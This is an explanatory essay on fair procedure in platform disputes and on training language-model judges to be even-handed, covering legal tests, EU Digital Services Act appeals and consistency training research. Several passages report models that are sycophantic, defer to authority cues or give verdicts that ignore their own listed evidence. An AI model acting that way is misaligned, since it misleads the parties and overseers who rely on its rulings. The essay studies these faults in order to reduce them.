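Finally, the parties' wealth should make no difference. US federal judges swear to "do equal right to the poor and to the rich", and a dispute system that followed the same rule would neither defer to the brand nor automatically sympathise with the seller. The idea is at least as old as Leviticus 19:15, which forbids judges to favour the poor or defer to the great.

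### How much procedure a small seller should get

These principles don't settle how much procedure each case deserves. A full trial over every handbag would cost more than the handbags. American courts approach the problem through a dispute over disability benefits, which the Social Security Administration stopped paying to George Eldridge in 1972 after an exchange of letters. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing in person first. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) lists three factors for deciding such cases:

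1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and how much additional safeguards would probably help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because he had already been able to answer the evidence in writing and the Court thought that disability decisions rested mostly on reliable medical reports. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, anyone who won a later hearing also received full back payment. But back payment can come too late. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost its home and furniture and was sleeping in one bed.

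The second factor was hard to measure. Officials reversed 58.6% of the decisions that claimants appealed after an internal reconsideration, but only 3.3% of all decisions. As with disputed copyright claims, the gap arises because people mostly challenge decisions they think are wrong.

In the handbag case, the seller's interest is the price of the bag and perhaps the standing of her account. If the marketplace provides most of her income, losing the account could be as serious as losing benefits was for Eldridge. The risk of error depends on how well the brand can identify a fake from photographs and whether it also complains about genuine bags that it doesn't want resold. The brand's fame matters only if it predicts either of these. The marketplace's own costs and the losses of buyers who receive fakes would take the place of the government's interest.

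Suppose the marketplace gets 1,000 such complaints, 100 of them wrong, and each wrongful removal costs a seller $300. Warning sellers a day in advance would let half of the wrongly accused clear themselves, saving them $15,000. Reading the replies would cost $2,000. During that day, one in 20 of the 900 fakes would sell, and each buyer would lose $200, or $9,000 in total. The warning would therefore be worth its combined cost of $11,000. If one in ten fakes sold, buyers would lose $18,000, and the marketplace should remove the listings before hearing from sellers. It could also pause sales of the bag for a day without deleting the listing, which would protect buyers at much less cost to the seller.

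The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the Court's test values procedure mainly for preventing errors and neglects dignity and equality. The handbag calculation has the same weakness. It could justify a warning for a $20,000 watch but not for a $20 scarf, so a luxury dealer would get a hearing and a person clearing out her wardrobe would not. The three factors are useful for deciding how elaborate a procedure should be, but everyone should get basic notice, reasons and a chance to reply, whatever the item is worth.

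### Technological due process and private platforms

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argues that traditional hearings don't work well when government software makes the decision. A programmer who misstates a rule can harm more people than an official who misreads it in one case, because the error changes the policy for everyone without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Citron describes how programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. A claimant can't uncover a mistake like this at a hearing if the agency can't reconstruct how the software reached its result.

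Citron proposed that agencies keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each automated decision. She also proposed that hearing officers should learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, and should explain in detail any reliance on a computer's answer. She thought the *Mathews* factors could undervalue such measures, because investigating a software fault looks too expensive in a single claimant's case even though the correction helps everyone whose case the software decides. An audit trail for a language model can preserve the file, the instructions and the model's version, but the model has no list of rules to record, so the trail won't show how much the brand's letterhead affected the decision.

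The handbag seller couldn't rely on constitutional due process, because the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments restrict the federal government and the states. Michigan's unemployment claimants could sue over automated fraud findings under their state's constitution because the agency was a public body. By contrast, a federal appeals court held in *Prager University v. Google* (2020) that YouTube is a private company and doesn't become a government by hosting public speech. Constitutional limits can still apply to a private company in some cases, such as when the government compels it to act.

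One reason for the distinction is that companies have constitutional rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform's choice of which posts to display can be protected expression. Another reason is that a dissatisfied customer can usually go elsewhere, though leaving does little good for a seller whose buyers all use one marketplace. Legislators can still require private companies to follow fair procedures, and the EU has done so.

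### Reasons and internal complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the DSA, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, requires a hosting service that restricts a user's content, payments or account to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term applied, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the result. If a complaint prompted the decision, the service discloses this where relevant, but it names the complainant only "where strictly necessary".

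Article 17 therefore lets the handbag seller find out why her listing disappeared, but she may only find out afterwards, and she may not learn who complained. An exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content stops spammers from demanding thousands of explanations, but an honest seller whom the marketplace mistakes for a spammer may get no explanation either.

Under Article 20, an online platform must accept complaints about its decisions, free of charge, for at least six months. Both the seller and the brand can use this procedure, since it also covers a refusal to act on a notice. The platform must reverse a decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and must explain the outcome. Platforms run by micro and small companies are generally exempt. According to the DSA's preamble, users shouldn't have to cite legal provisions or write elaborate legal explanations, which helps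 people without lawyers.

Appropriately qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The wording does not specify how much a person has to do. A platform would clearly comply if an employee read the receipt and decided whether it was genuine. It is less clear whether it would comply if an employee approved a model's drafts in batches, though the preamble refers to human review wherever a platform uses automation.

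The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In *DSA appeals*, Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, counting partial reversals, among the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. These figures don't measure the error rate of moderation as a whole, because people choose which decisions to appeal, but they show that internal appeals often succeed even though the platform is reviewing its own work. The platform has usually made the accusation too, since 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platform's terms rather than responding to a report of illegal content.

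A right to complain is of little use to people who cannot submit evidence. The European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that users could not attach documents, such as proof that they owned a Facebook page. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made Meta's promises to fix this legally binding and gave the company four months to comply. Users will get a text box and space for three supporting files, according to the Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

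Meta also agreed to cut the number of clicks needed to reach its form for reporting illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* had described how such forms wear people down until they give up or instead report a breach of the platform's rules, a type of report that creates fewer duties for the platform. The change mostly helps individuals, who have less practice with forms than companies do. But Martha Dimitratou of the campaign group Repro Uncensored told Stroebele Romero that Meta should still explain who will examine the new evidence and how far software will be involved.

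### Outside dispute bodies

A user who doesn't trust the platform's own review can choose an outside dispute body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies for up to five years at a time. Each must be independent of platforms, users and people who send notices, and must not link its members' pay to the outcome. It normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decisions aren't binding, but both sides must engage in good faith, and either can still go to court.

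The EU had eleven out-of-court dispute bodies in September 2026, all free to users, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). They cover different subjects. Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body, excludes copyright, so it couldn't hear a European guitar teacher's copyright dispute over her lesson. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in Dublin in September, accepts intellectual property cases and has a panel of independent lawyers.

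Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how a case proceeds. The user fills in a form, and the centre checks that the dispute is eligible and asks the platform for the disputed content. Its staff then decide whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. If the platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. Decisions took 65 days on average.

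Between April 2025 and March 2026 the centre made more than 10,200 decisions, 72% of them defaults. In the remaining cases, where its staff saw the content, they overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

| What the user challenged | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove someone else's content | Over 2,100 | 63% |
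| Suspension of the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In about seven in ten of the reviewed cases, therefore, the complainant wanted someone else's material removed. The steps the centre describes don't include a reply from the person who posted the material. Likewise, if the handbag seller took her case to an outside body, her opponent would be the marketplace, not the brand, so Article 21 would not oblige the brand to answer her evidence. The procedure is designed for disputes between a user and a platform, and it can leave out one party to the original dispute.

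Deciding by default against a platform that withholds evidence rightly puts the burden of proof on the platform, because it has the content and the user may not. But the platform learns nothing from a default about whether its decision was wrong, and can ignore the result. The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where the centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes and saw the relevant content in fewer than 150.

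*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) compares the results of several dispute settlement bodies. User Rights, a German body that employs two of the paper's authors, rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of cases that received a substantive legal review. Complainants eventually got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and 53% against LinkedIn, but in fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. A high rate of overturned decisions is therefore a poor guide to how much the system helps complainants.

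#### Who pays the fees

Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system's fees reward quantity over quality. They have an interest in the matter because they coordinate a working group of platforms, which pay the fees, but their argument rests on an experiment that influenced the law. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated content moderation as a laboratory game. An outside dispute process with binding decisions made the platform's own decisions more accurate when the complainant paid a significant fee, and the platform refunded it and paid the dispute body only if the complainant won.

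The final DSA made decisions non-binding and user fees optional. Users choose which dispute body hears their case, so a body that charges them loses business to free ones. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and Hungary abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues say that platforms now pay regardless of who wins, so a body earns more by taking more cases, whether or not they have merit.

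A refundable fee would discourage weak cases, but it would discourage people with little at stake most of all. Let *f* be the fee, *v* the value of winning and *p* the chance of winning. Bringing a case is worthwhile if

*pv* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which rearranges to *p* > *f* / (*v* + *f*).

With a €10 fee, someone who wants to restore a post worth €20 to her needs at least a one-in-three chance of winning for a dispute to be worthwhile. A business with €2,000 at stake needs only a 0.5% chance. If the platform carried out only one decision in ten, the individual would need an 83% chance. Bringing back the fee without getting platforms to carry out more decisions would therefore shut out many individuals with good cases.

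Impress describes its costs differently, saying that platforms pay in matters found against them. If a body's income depended entirely on finding against the platform, it would have the same incentive as the mayor in *Tumey*. Article 21 forbids linking the pay of a body's members to the outcome, but a body that needs income to survive could still favour the result that earns it a fee. A flat fee for each eligible case, whichever side wins, avoids that problem. Regulators could then check a sample of decisions for quality before renewing a body's certificate.

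The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists five problem areas: fees, which disputes are eligible, how platforms share information, how they tell users about the dispute settlement bodies, and whether they carry out the bodies' decisions. In December the Commission invited public comments for a wider evaluation of the DSA, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

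### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 prioritizes the fast removal of intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated fakes. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The person shown, or someone acting for them, must sign the request and state in good faith that the publication was not consensual.

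The Act doesn't require a sworn statement, and it gives the uploader no counter-notice like the one in the DMCA. A platform is not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith. Platforms may offer an appeal, but the Act gives them no reason to.

The case for speed is strong because the complainant is usually an individual and more copies can spread every hour. Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the Act, said fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old Texas girl, stayed on Snapchat for almost nine months until he intervened. A fixed deadline makes complainants less dependent on such connections, which most families don't have.

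The relative harms of the two possible errors also support acting on limited evidence. If leaving up a genuine intimate image for a week is 20 times as harmful as wrongly hiding a lawful one for a week, a platform should act when the complaint has more than about a 5% chance of being valid (1/(1 + 20)). This justifies a temporary removal, like a bank's hold on a payment, but not a permanent one.

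Powerful people can also file removal requests under the Take It Down Act. Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use it himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The Act doesn't cover ordinary criticism, but a platform that has two days to respond and faces no penalty for removing too much may not check whether the Act covers a satirical picture. Civil-liberties groups raised this objection before the Act passed.

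Congress could have kept the deadline and let the uploader reply after the removal. The platform would remove the image within 48 hours, keep it down, and ask the uploader to show that it was lawful, for example because it is not intimate or the person in it agreed to publication. Copying the DMCA's counter-notice process would be dangerous here because it passes contact details between the parties, one of whom may be a violent former partner. A reviewer could handle the exchange without revealing either side's address.

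### Giving the parties more control

A more ambitious approach lets the parties run more of the case. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, borrow legal theory's distinction between inquisitorial systems, where the judge leads the investigation, and adversarial ones, where the parties gather and present the evidence and the judge mainly keeps the process fair. Real legal systems combine elements of both.

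The researchers interviewed five moderators and seven users of Discord, a chat service whose communities have volunteer moderators. They found that most reporting there was inquisitorial, meaning that moderators decided what evidence to collect and whom to contact, sometimes without the reporting user's consent. One moderator usually disregarded messages with an "edited" tag, even though the edit might only have fixed a typo. Reported users often learned that they had broken a rule but not which message had broken it.

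Wang and colleagues would let users choose which parts of a private conversation to disclose, object to a moderator they consider biased, and reveal their identity to only some moderators or only at the end of the investigation. One user said that a moderator who knew she was a woman would dismiss her report as oversensitive. But moderators had a reason to want names, because a person's history can reveal a grudge. Better tools for forwarding messages could let the platform confirm that a conversation took place instead of relying on screenshots, which are easy to fake.

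These powers are open to abuse. A user could disclose only the messages that help her, pick a sympathetic moderator or flood the system with false reports. In court, the other side can challenge doubtful evidence and the judge can punish lying, but someone banned from an online community can often return under a new name. Adversarial procedures also take more time than volunteers usually have. The researchers therefore recommend adding some adversarial elements to the existing system rather than replacing it.

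Twelve interviews can show how people experience a procedure, but not whether a different one would reach better decisions, and the legal research that Wang and colleagues cite is mixed on accuracy. The disputes studied were also between individuals. When a company faces an individual, giving the parties more control favours the side with more staff and experience, as Galanter's account of repeat players would predict. Letting each side see and answer the other's evidence is still worth adopting, but the dispute system should itself ask both sides for missing facts.

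### When a second decision is a real appeal

If a language model makes the first decision, the cheapest way to handle an appeal is to ask another model. This can help if the respondent supplies new information. If the first decision was based only on the brand's complaint, even the same model might well decide differently after seeing the seller's receipt. But this only gives the seller the hearing she should have had at the start, and doesn't protect her from a fault in how the model reads receipts or responds to famous brands.

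Suppose two models decide the same 1,000 disputes and each gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in about ten cases and they disagree in about 180. Those 180 cases include 90 of the first model's 100 errors, so a person who reads only the disagreements could correct most of that model's errors. If the second model repeats 60 of the first one's errors, the two disagree in only 80 cases, which include 40 of the first model's errors. If the models are identical and always give the same answer, the appeal would correct nothing.

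Models from different companies are not fully independent either. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A second model should therefore at least come from another developer and decide without seeing the first one's conclusion. Even then, the two models can share tendencies, such as trusting official sources, that they learned from similar text.

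Human review doesn't automatically make an appeal independent of the model. An employee who has 30 seconds for each case, sees the model's recommendation first and must justify every reversal to a manager will mostly repeat the model's decisions. A reviewer adds independence if she can open the original evidence, question either party, form a view before reading the model's answer and reverse the model's decision without penalty. She also needs enough time. If a careful review takes ten minutes, one person can complete about 40 in a working day, so a platform with 4,000 appeals a day needs about 100 reviewers.

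A company that can't afford human review of every appeal can reserve it for the most serious ones, such as appeals against closing an account that provides someone's income. For a hidden comment, a second model with new evidence may be enough, provided the user can still reach a person if she loses again. The reviewer should also have no stake in the result. A marketplace employee who is independent of the model may still not be independent of a brand that is one of the marketplace's largest advertisers. In that case, an outside body is the better choice.

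### What to tell the respondent

No appeal will help a respondent who doesn't know what she is answering. Before the decision where possible, and otherwise as soon as it takes effect, a dispute system should tell her:

- who complained, and what authority they have to do so;
- which item they object to, and which rule they say it breaks;
- what evidence they supplied, with copies of any documents;
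- whether software made or recommended the decision;
- whether the complainant had priority, or its track record counted in its favour;
- how to reply, by when, and what happens if she doesn't.

The DSA already requires much of this, but it treats naming the complainant as an exception. Companies and public bodies should normally be named, because unless the seller knows who sent the complaint, she can't tell the marketplace that the brand sold her the bag or that the complaint comes from a rival. Individuals need more protection, because someone who reports a threat or an intimate image may face retaliation. Anonymity should depend on the danger of disclosure, not the complainant's size, so a small shop that reports a violent customer could also stay anonymous. The system would still verify the sender's identity.

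As with fraud detection, the brand can keep its full list of security features secret and still tell the seller that the stitching on the strap looks wrong. An independent examiner can see the rest. If the brand won't identify any fault to the seller or show its evidence to an examiner, the marketplace should disregard that evidence and decide the case on the remaining evidence.

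## Training a model to decide even-handedly

A model that ignored every name in a case file would judge poorly, because some questions in a dispute depend on who is involved. A record label may complain about the use of a recording only if it owns the recording, and a removal order counts only if the body that issued it had the power to do so. Some trademark claims depend on how well known the mark is, partly because people are more likely to have copied a famous name. A party's identity can also determine which rules apply, as when consumer law gives a private buyer rights that a trader lacks.

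The complainant's identity should make no difference to whether the alleged facts are true, such as whether the guitar teacher had a licence or the handbag is fake. Even where a rule makes identity relevant, the complainant's size is a poor substitute for the fact the rule depends on. For example, a firm's size doesn't reliably show whether its trademark is famous.

The aim of training is therefore a verdict that changes when a legally relevant fact about a party changes, and otherwise stays the same. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for consistency, expresses the requirement to stay the same as

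*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*),

where *x* is the case file, *f* is the model's decision and *g* is an irrelevant change, such as a different letterhead.

### Deciding the merits without the names

A dispute system can pursue this aim without training by splitting the decision into two stages. In the merits stage, software replaces the parties' names with "Party A" and "Party B" in random order and removes letterheads, logos and job titles. It should also avoid the words "complainant" and "respondent", since the models that Pawar and colleagues tested tended to favour complainants. The model answers factual questions, such as how much of the recording the video contains and whether a licence covers it, and cites evidence for each answer. The system then locks these findings.

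The parties' names are visible again in the identity stage. A person, a fixed rule or a separate model checks who owns the recording, whether the sender may act for the owner, and who bears the burden of proof. If the label doesn't own the recording, its complaint fails regardless of the findings from the merits stage. Otherwise, those locked findings decide the case.

Hiding the parties' names fails when the facts reveal who they are. The title of a famous song may be enough for a model to identify the label that owns it. A letter that cites six court decisions probably came from a lawyer, and in a dispute over a dismissal one side is obviously the employer. Deleting such details can also delete evidence, because nobody can judge the effect on the market for a song without knowing which song it is. A platform can check its masking by having another model guess which party is the institution.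 The masking works if the guesses are right about half the time, but has achieved little if they are right nine times in ten.

A model might also revise its view of the merits when the names return. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested for this with five small models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which judged pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries, but a label attributed one of them to an older kind of program. The models chose the summary they thought was better, then saw the same pair with the labels swapped. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made little difference.

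A procedure called proof before preference worked much better, with the models changing only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. The model writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. Once the notes are locked, it scores the summaries from the notes alone and adds up the scores.

Much of that stability may come from ties. Without labels, the models called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties under the proof-before-preference method and none under the ordinary prompt. Two human readers called 92 and 94 of 100 pairs ties, so the ties were mostly reasonable. But few of these pairs had a deserving winner, so the test can't measure how much accuracy the method loses when one side is right. In a dispute, a tie means the party with the burden of proof loses, so a model that called clear cases ties would reject many valid claims. The method also takes extra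 steps, so each decision is slower and more expensive.

A model can still ignore its locked notes when it reaches a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes models that listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave one-sided verdicts that ignored some of it. A fixed formula for turning findings into a verdict would prevent this where the law is simple enough. Fair use has no such formula, so a reviewer would have to compare the verdict with the notes.

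### Warning the model, or asking it to check itself

Telling the model about the bias takes less compute than training it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. One adds a warning to the prompt before the model decides. The other, self-debiasing, has the model examine its decision for bias and then decide again.

To test for authority bias, the researchers took 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They added invented citations and academic language to the wrong answers and left the right ones plain. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer.

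| Model | Ordinary prompt | Self-debiasing | Prior warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 questions wrong with the ordinary prompt. Self-debiasing, in which the model checked its own answer, corrected 28 of them, and a prior warning corrected 62. In its checks, the model typically identified the citation as false but still judged its choice unbiased because the wrong answer was at least relevant to the question. It is apparently easier for a model to discount a source before forming a view than to acknowledge the source's influence afterwards.

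Yin and colleagues tested seven biases, and self-debiasing improved the results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 percentage points. The exception was gpt-oss-120b in the test of answer order, where it gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped 78.2% of the time, down from 80.0%. Warnings also made a few results slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.6's consistency when the order changed fell from 87.4% to 85.6%, and its accuracy in the test of impressive formatting fell from 97.6% to 96.8%. Self-debiasing also requires extra runs of the model for every case.

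The authority test is flawed because the citations always accompanied the wrong answer, so a model could have got a perfect score by rejecting every citation. This matters for disputes because a record label's documents are often genuine. A warning in a dispute system should therefore say that a name or title proves nothing about the merits, and that a document counts for whatever it shows.

### Training on paired cases

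Training can build the same habit into the model. The developer writes each case twice, swapping the parties' status and keeping the evidence the same. In one version, a major label complains about the guitar teacher's lesson. In the other, an independent songwriter complains about the same lesson posted by a large broadcaster. In both versions, the complainant owns the recording and the respondent has the same licence.

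The swap must not change the merits by accident. A broadcaster's lesson may sound more commercial than a teacher's, for example, and commercial purpose matters to fair use. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* describes using a second model to check that the better answer in each pair is still better after the researchers add an identity.

During training, the developer adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. For paired cases, a suitable loss is

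*L* = *L*(task) + *λD*(*P*, *P*′).

The task loss, *L*(task), is high when the model gives the correct verdict a low probability. *P* and *P*′ are the probabilities the model gives each verdict in the two versions, *D* is the distance between them, and the weight *λ* sets how heavily the loss penalizes that distance.

Suppose the licence plainly covers the lesson, so the video should stay up in both versions. The model gives removal a probability of 70% when the label complains and 30% when the songwriter does. Its task loss is the average of −ln 0.3 and −ln 0.7, or 0.78. The simplest distance between two-option verdicts is the difference in the probability of removal, here 0.40. The table compares this model with three that treat the complainants alike.

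| Probability of removal (label, songwriter) | Task loss | Distance | Total, *λ* = 0.5 | Total, *λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| 70%, 70% | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 30%, 30% | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The last model has the lowest loss at either weight, as it should. But at a weight of 2, the model that is probably wrong about both respondents has a lower loss than the one that is wrong only when the label complains. A heavy penalty can therefore train a model to make the same mistake for everyone, if that is easier to learn than deciding correctly. Without the task loss, the three consistent models would score equally well.

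In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a loss of this form at Meta. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on pairs of requests that differed only in a person's race or gender, and penalised differences in the probability of each next word. The model did well on multiple-choice tests of bias. When it wrote freely, however, it inserted short remarks about the person's group, and the two answers grew less alike as they went on. A dispute model could similarly give both respondents the same verdict but write more condescending reasons to the teacher.

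### Consistency training since 2024

Correct verdicts are hard to obtain, so researchers have also tried training models for consistency alone. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo questions and kept its answers. They then added a hint to each question, such as a user saying which option seemed right, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. Schuster and colleagues' remedy for repeated claims uses the same idea.

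Before training, the hint made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often. After training, the effect was 3 points, a reduction of 86%. The average effect of eight biases that the training had not covered fell by 37%, from 43 points to 27. Training did little to reduce the effect of option order (51 points before, 49 after) or of a written argument for the wrong answer (67 before, 59 after). Those exceptions matter in disputes, where a party with a good lawyer can submit a written argument for its side.

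Newer models have less to gain from this training. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86.0% of the time, and training raised this to 89.2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. Gemma 3 27B improved more, from 67.8% to 79.5%, and its exam score rose slightly. A variant that trains the model's internal activity to match what it would be without the suggestion did about equally well.

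Consistency training assumes that the model's original answer was good, so it can make a bad habit more stable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports that it amplified sycophancy in models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic. The paper recommends fixing sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterward.

A more basic problem is that the model may learn to ignore good information. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four versions of consistency training. They took questions that a model got wrong on its own and added a hint at either the right answer or a different wrong one. All four versions reduced the influence of both hints about equally. Averaged over the two models, the reductions differed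 by at most 7 percentage points, and the right hint usually lost more influence.

A model can satisfy the objective by ignoring the hint whether or not the hint is right, which explains the result. In a dispute system, the same training could make a model disregard a genuine court order as well as an impressive letterhead. Gupta and colleagues tried using the correct answers to choose which examples to keep, but this mostly weakened the whole effect.

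The training also worked best when hints came at the start of the prompt, where they had appeared during training. When wrong hints came at the end, two of the four versions removed less than a tenth of their influence. A dispute model trained to ignore letterheads might therefore still defer to a job title in the signature. Placing hints throughout the training prompts made one version work for hints at the end too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the start. Both models are small and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

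#### Making the cue useless as a guide

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, rewarded correct answers directly. They added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to exam questions and made the claims right only half the time, so that the model could not gain by always following them or always opposing them. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and a bonus if it had resisted a wrong claim. It lost points for following a wrong claim and for answering wrongly when the claim was right. The second penalty stops the model from learning to contradict the majority automatically.

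After training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy under misleading claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. The training included no appeals to authority, but it helped with those too. On questions from the same subjects as the training, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 74.0% when an appeal to authority supported the wrong answer and from 69.5% to 89.4% when it supported the right one. The gap between those two conditions grew from 9 points to 15, so the model did not become indifferent to authority. It mainly became better at answering the questions, which is also useful in a judge.

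This suggests training dispute systems on cases in which the institution deserves to win half the time, even where real complainants win far more often, as they do in domain name disputes.

### How training can go wrong

#### Raters who share the bias

Developers often train a model with a reward model, a program that learns to score answers from people's preferences. If those people favoured confident institutions, the reward model may too. Demir and colleagues found that their reward model tended to score the same answer higher when the request mentioned a white or male person. Ordinary training with this reward model made answers more helpful but also widened the differences between groups.

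The most successful remedy in Demir and colleagues' tests was to compare both answers under the same request. They rewrote the answer for the man so that it referred to a woman, then scored it against the woman's answer as if both were for her. Any bonus the reward model gave to one kind of request then applied to both answers and cancelled out. This reduced the growth of bias but didn't prevent it. The developer of a dispute system could similarly give both rulings the same party names before scoring them, but the tests covered race and gender, so the effect on bias related to institutional status is unknown.

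#### Labels from past decisions

A platform's old decisions may be a poor source of correct answers for training, because its reviewers may have deferred to large complainants. Suppose the old decisions in the licence case were removal when the label complained and no removal when the songwriter did. A model that gives removal a 70% probability for the label and 30% for the songwriter now has a task loss of only 0.36. With a penalty weight of 0.5, its total loss is 0.56, lower than the 0.69 of a model that gives 50% to both, so training would reward deference despite the penalty.

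Raising the weight to 2 doesn't fix the training. Because the two labels contradict each other, the loss is then lowest when the model gives exactly 50% in both versions, which is even-handed but useless. The developer needs a single label for both versions, from someone who judged the evidence without seeing the names.

Training on old answers can also make a model worse in general. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, Gemini's exam score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

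#### Overcorrection and empty balance

Developers who want to stop a model from deferring to institutions may train it on well-known cases of corporate abuse. If the individual deserves to win 80 of 100 training cases, a model that learns to side with the individual automatically will be right 80% of the time. Adding a copy of each case with the parties' status swapped corrects the imbalance, because the institution then deserves to win as often as the individual does.

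A model can also look balanced by never committing to an answer. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, when they trained Qwen3-14B to treat left-wing and right-wing topics alike. Rewarding only balance pushed the model towards hedging on everything, while rewarding only helpfulness pushed it towards agreeing with the user. They trained for both, and in the balance exercises they multiplied the two scores so that a balanced but empty answer would receive a low reward. The model's score for balanced framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Training for a dispute model could likewise reward equal treatment of both sides only when the verdict is also correct.

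#### Cases in which the verdict should change

The training set also needs contrast cases, pairs that would expose a model that has learned to distrust institutions or to ignore identity altogether.

| Pair of cases | Correct result | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A label complains about a whole album posted with one spoken sentence; a songwriter complains about a broadcaster that did the same | Removal in both | Sympathy for the weaker party |
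| The company has a signed contract that settles the dispute; the individual has it | The party with the contract wins | Ignoring evidence because of who supplied it |
| A verified court order demands removal; an unverified email uses the same words | The platform obeys only the order | Ignoring legal authority, or accepting a mere claim of it |
| The photographer sends a copyright notice; the person in the photograph sends it | Usually only the photographer's notice is valid | Ignoring who owns the right |
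| A new domain name matches a nationally known brand; it matches the name of one distant shop | Bad faith is more likely in the case of the known brand | Ignoring the fame of a mark |

In the last three pairs, the distance penalty would count against correct answers, so the developer should switch it off for those pairs and keep the task loss. Demir and colleagues did something similar with 2,582 pairs. They labelled 1,737 as cases where the person's group should make no difference, 379 where it should, and 466 where either treatment was reasonable. In one experiment, they trained on the pairs with a clear answer and applied the penalty only where the group should make no difference.

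This preserved the quality of written answers in cases where the group mattered, whereas ordinary training lowered it. But on multiple-choice questions that called for different treatment, the model trained with the most successful remedy answered fewer correctly than the model trained without it. On a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, the gap between groups grew as much as under ordinary training. Contrast cases therefore reduce the risk that a model will ignore relevant status, but don't remove it. The labels are also open to argument. Lawyers would agree that a court order matters, but might disagree about whether a company's long experience with copyright should make its mistakes less excusable.

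### What developers' own rules require

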